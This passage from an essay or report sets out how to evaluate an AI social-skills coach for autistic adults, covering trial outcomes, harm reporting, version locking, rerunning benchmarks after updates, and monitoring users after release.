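*The Effect of Virtual Reality–Based Social Cognitive Training for Autistic Adults* (Andresen, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2026) describes STEPS, a trial of a related method, as the largest of its kind. The researchers plan to assign 140 autistic adults in Denmark to either usual care alone or usual care plus 12 weekly sessions in virtual reality. Assessors who don't know who had the training will test everyone after three and six months. The researchers expected results in December 2026. STEPS should be more informative than earlier small studies, but because it compares the training only with usual care, it can't separate the effect of the training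 from that of 12 hours of attention.

**Outcomes.** The main outcome should be progress towards goals that users choose before they know their group. The trial should measure the costs too:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| The user's own goals | Assessors who don't know the user's group rate progress on two or three goals, such as eating lunch with somebody once a week |
| Strain | Users report how tiring their conversations were and how long they needed to recover |
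| Masking | Users report how often they hid stimming, sensory overload or other traits |
| The partner's experience | Autistic and non-autistic partners, who don't know the user's group, say whether they felt understood and would like to talk again |
| Harms | Both groups answer the same questions about distress, conflict, lost work and reasons for stopping |

The CAT-Q total isn't an adequate measure of masking, because using a helpful script can raise it. Researchers should ask about all these outcomes when the training ends, and again six months and a year later. If users gave more of the expected replies but made no more progress on their own goals, the coach would mainly have taught them to pass its test.

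Autism researchers have often neglected harms. *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science* cites a review of 289 reports on early interventions for autistic children, in which only 10% mentioned adverse events and eight described how the researchers had monitored them. *Quality-of-life measurement in randomised controlled trials of mental health interventions* found that some trials with autistic adults also failed to report harms. Conflicts of interest are also common in the field, so people with no stake in the coach should run the trial and analyse the results.

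### After release and after each update

A trial's results apply to the version that participants used. The planned trial for athletes locks its software before it starts, and the maker of a social-skills coach should do the same. The maker will want to update the model after the trial, and any update could change what the coach teaches. Replacing only the AI judge could change the scoring standard. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most advice in regulated fields unsafe, unlike the other judges.

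Before each update, the maker should rerun the paired prompts, rescore the same 200 replies, and check which verdicts changed as well as the overall rates. Suppose the new version wrongly corrects ten more replies by autistic writers and stops wrongly correcting two others. The wrongful-correction rate would rise from 24% to 32%. If the update were equally likely to change a verdict in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The maker should hold back the update and read those 12 replies.

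NDBench's queries, profiles and code are public on its project page, *Do Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence?*, so a developer can run the test on a newer model. One of the two models tested, "gpt-5-chat-latest", has no dated version, so a rerun could give a different result because OpenAI changed the model. The developer should keep some test prompts private, because models may train on public ones.

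Stored prompts can't show what happens to users. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, notes that trials can't detect differences in rare harms, so the maker has to keep looking for them after release. It should monitor:

- how often users dispute a correction, and how often a human reviewer agrees with them
- how often the coach refuses to teach a convention, and whether somebody could have been hurt
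- which lessons users abandon, and why
- how tiring users find their conversations, in a short optional question every month
- reports of serious harm, such as losing a job or facing a harassment complaint after following the coach's advice.

To compare autistic and non-autistic users, the maker would need to know who is autistic. Muniganti and colleagues point out that communication profiles can reveal a disability and recommend storing them only on the user's device. To avoid collecting diagnoses from everyone, the maker can use the stored replies for routine comparisons and ask volunteers about their experience. The maker should also show the results to the panel that can hold back lessons.
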